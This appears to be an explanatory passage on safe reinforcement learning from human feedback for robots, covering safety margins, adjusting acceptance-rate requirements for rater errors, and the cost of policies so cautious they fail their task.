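A safety margin reduces a robot's usefulness only a little if the robot just has to run more slowly, but it can remove most of that usefulness if the robot has to work among obstacles. Before deciding how large a margin to use, a developer could plot usefulness against safety margin in simulation with a rough, hand-written cost function.

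Keeping a safety margin during training also has drawbacks. The method in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) kept its policy strictly inside the safety limits throughout, but ended further from the best possible reward than a standard method that repeatedly crossed them. The paper's bound on the number of human answers grows at least 128-fold each time the developer halves the acceptable error.

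With TraCeS, the developer sets a required acceptance rate instead of a cost limit, and can correct that rate for the raters' errors. Suppose a share u of episodes is truly unacceptable, and raters reject a share f of the acceptable episodes and accept a share m of the unacceptable ones. They then accept a share (1 − u)(1 − f) + u × m of all episodes.

| Rater's errors | Acceptance rate when 10% of episodes are truly unacceptable | Truly unacceptable share that a 90% requirement allows |
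|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| Misses 40% | 94% | 17% |
| 5% false alarms | 85.5% | 5% |
| 20% false alarms | 72% | None: even a perfect policy reaches only 80% |

A developer who knows that her raters miss 40% of violations should raise the safety requirement from 90% to 94%. If they give many false alarms, she should set it below 90%, but cautiously, because when Low and colleagues lowered it to 80% with correct labels, the Hopper policy exceeded its cost limit.

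### The case against excessive caution

Applying every remedy at once can make a policy too cautious to do its task, so false alarms can do more harm than wasting time. In the button task in Li and colleagues' comparison, RLSF kept the robot very safe, with a true cost of 4.3 when 40 was allowed, but the robot got nothing done. Its reward was −2.0, compared with 9.0 for a policy trained on the true costs. The caution came largely from the labels, which covered whole episodes. With a label for every step and a limit of 40, Chirra and colleagues had earlier got RLSF to within 6% of the best reward in a version of the goal task.

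If a robot fails at its job, the people in charge will switch it off, go back to what they used before, or loosen the limit until the robot is useful again, probably without knowing which of its precautions were justified. Low reward doesn't prove safety either. In AntRun, the agent lost over a third of its reward and still went over the limit. Extra weight or a lower cut-off is easiest to defend for specific hazards that the developer knows raters overlook, such as tailgating, because the car can then be cautious about following distance and otherwise drive normally.
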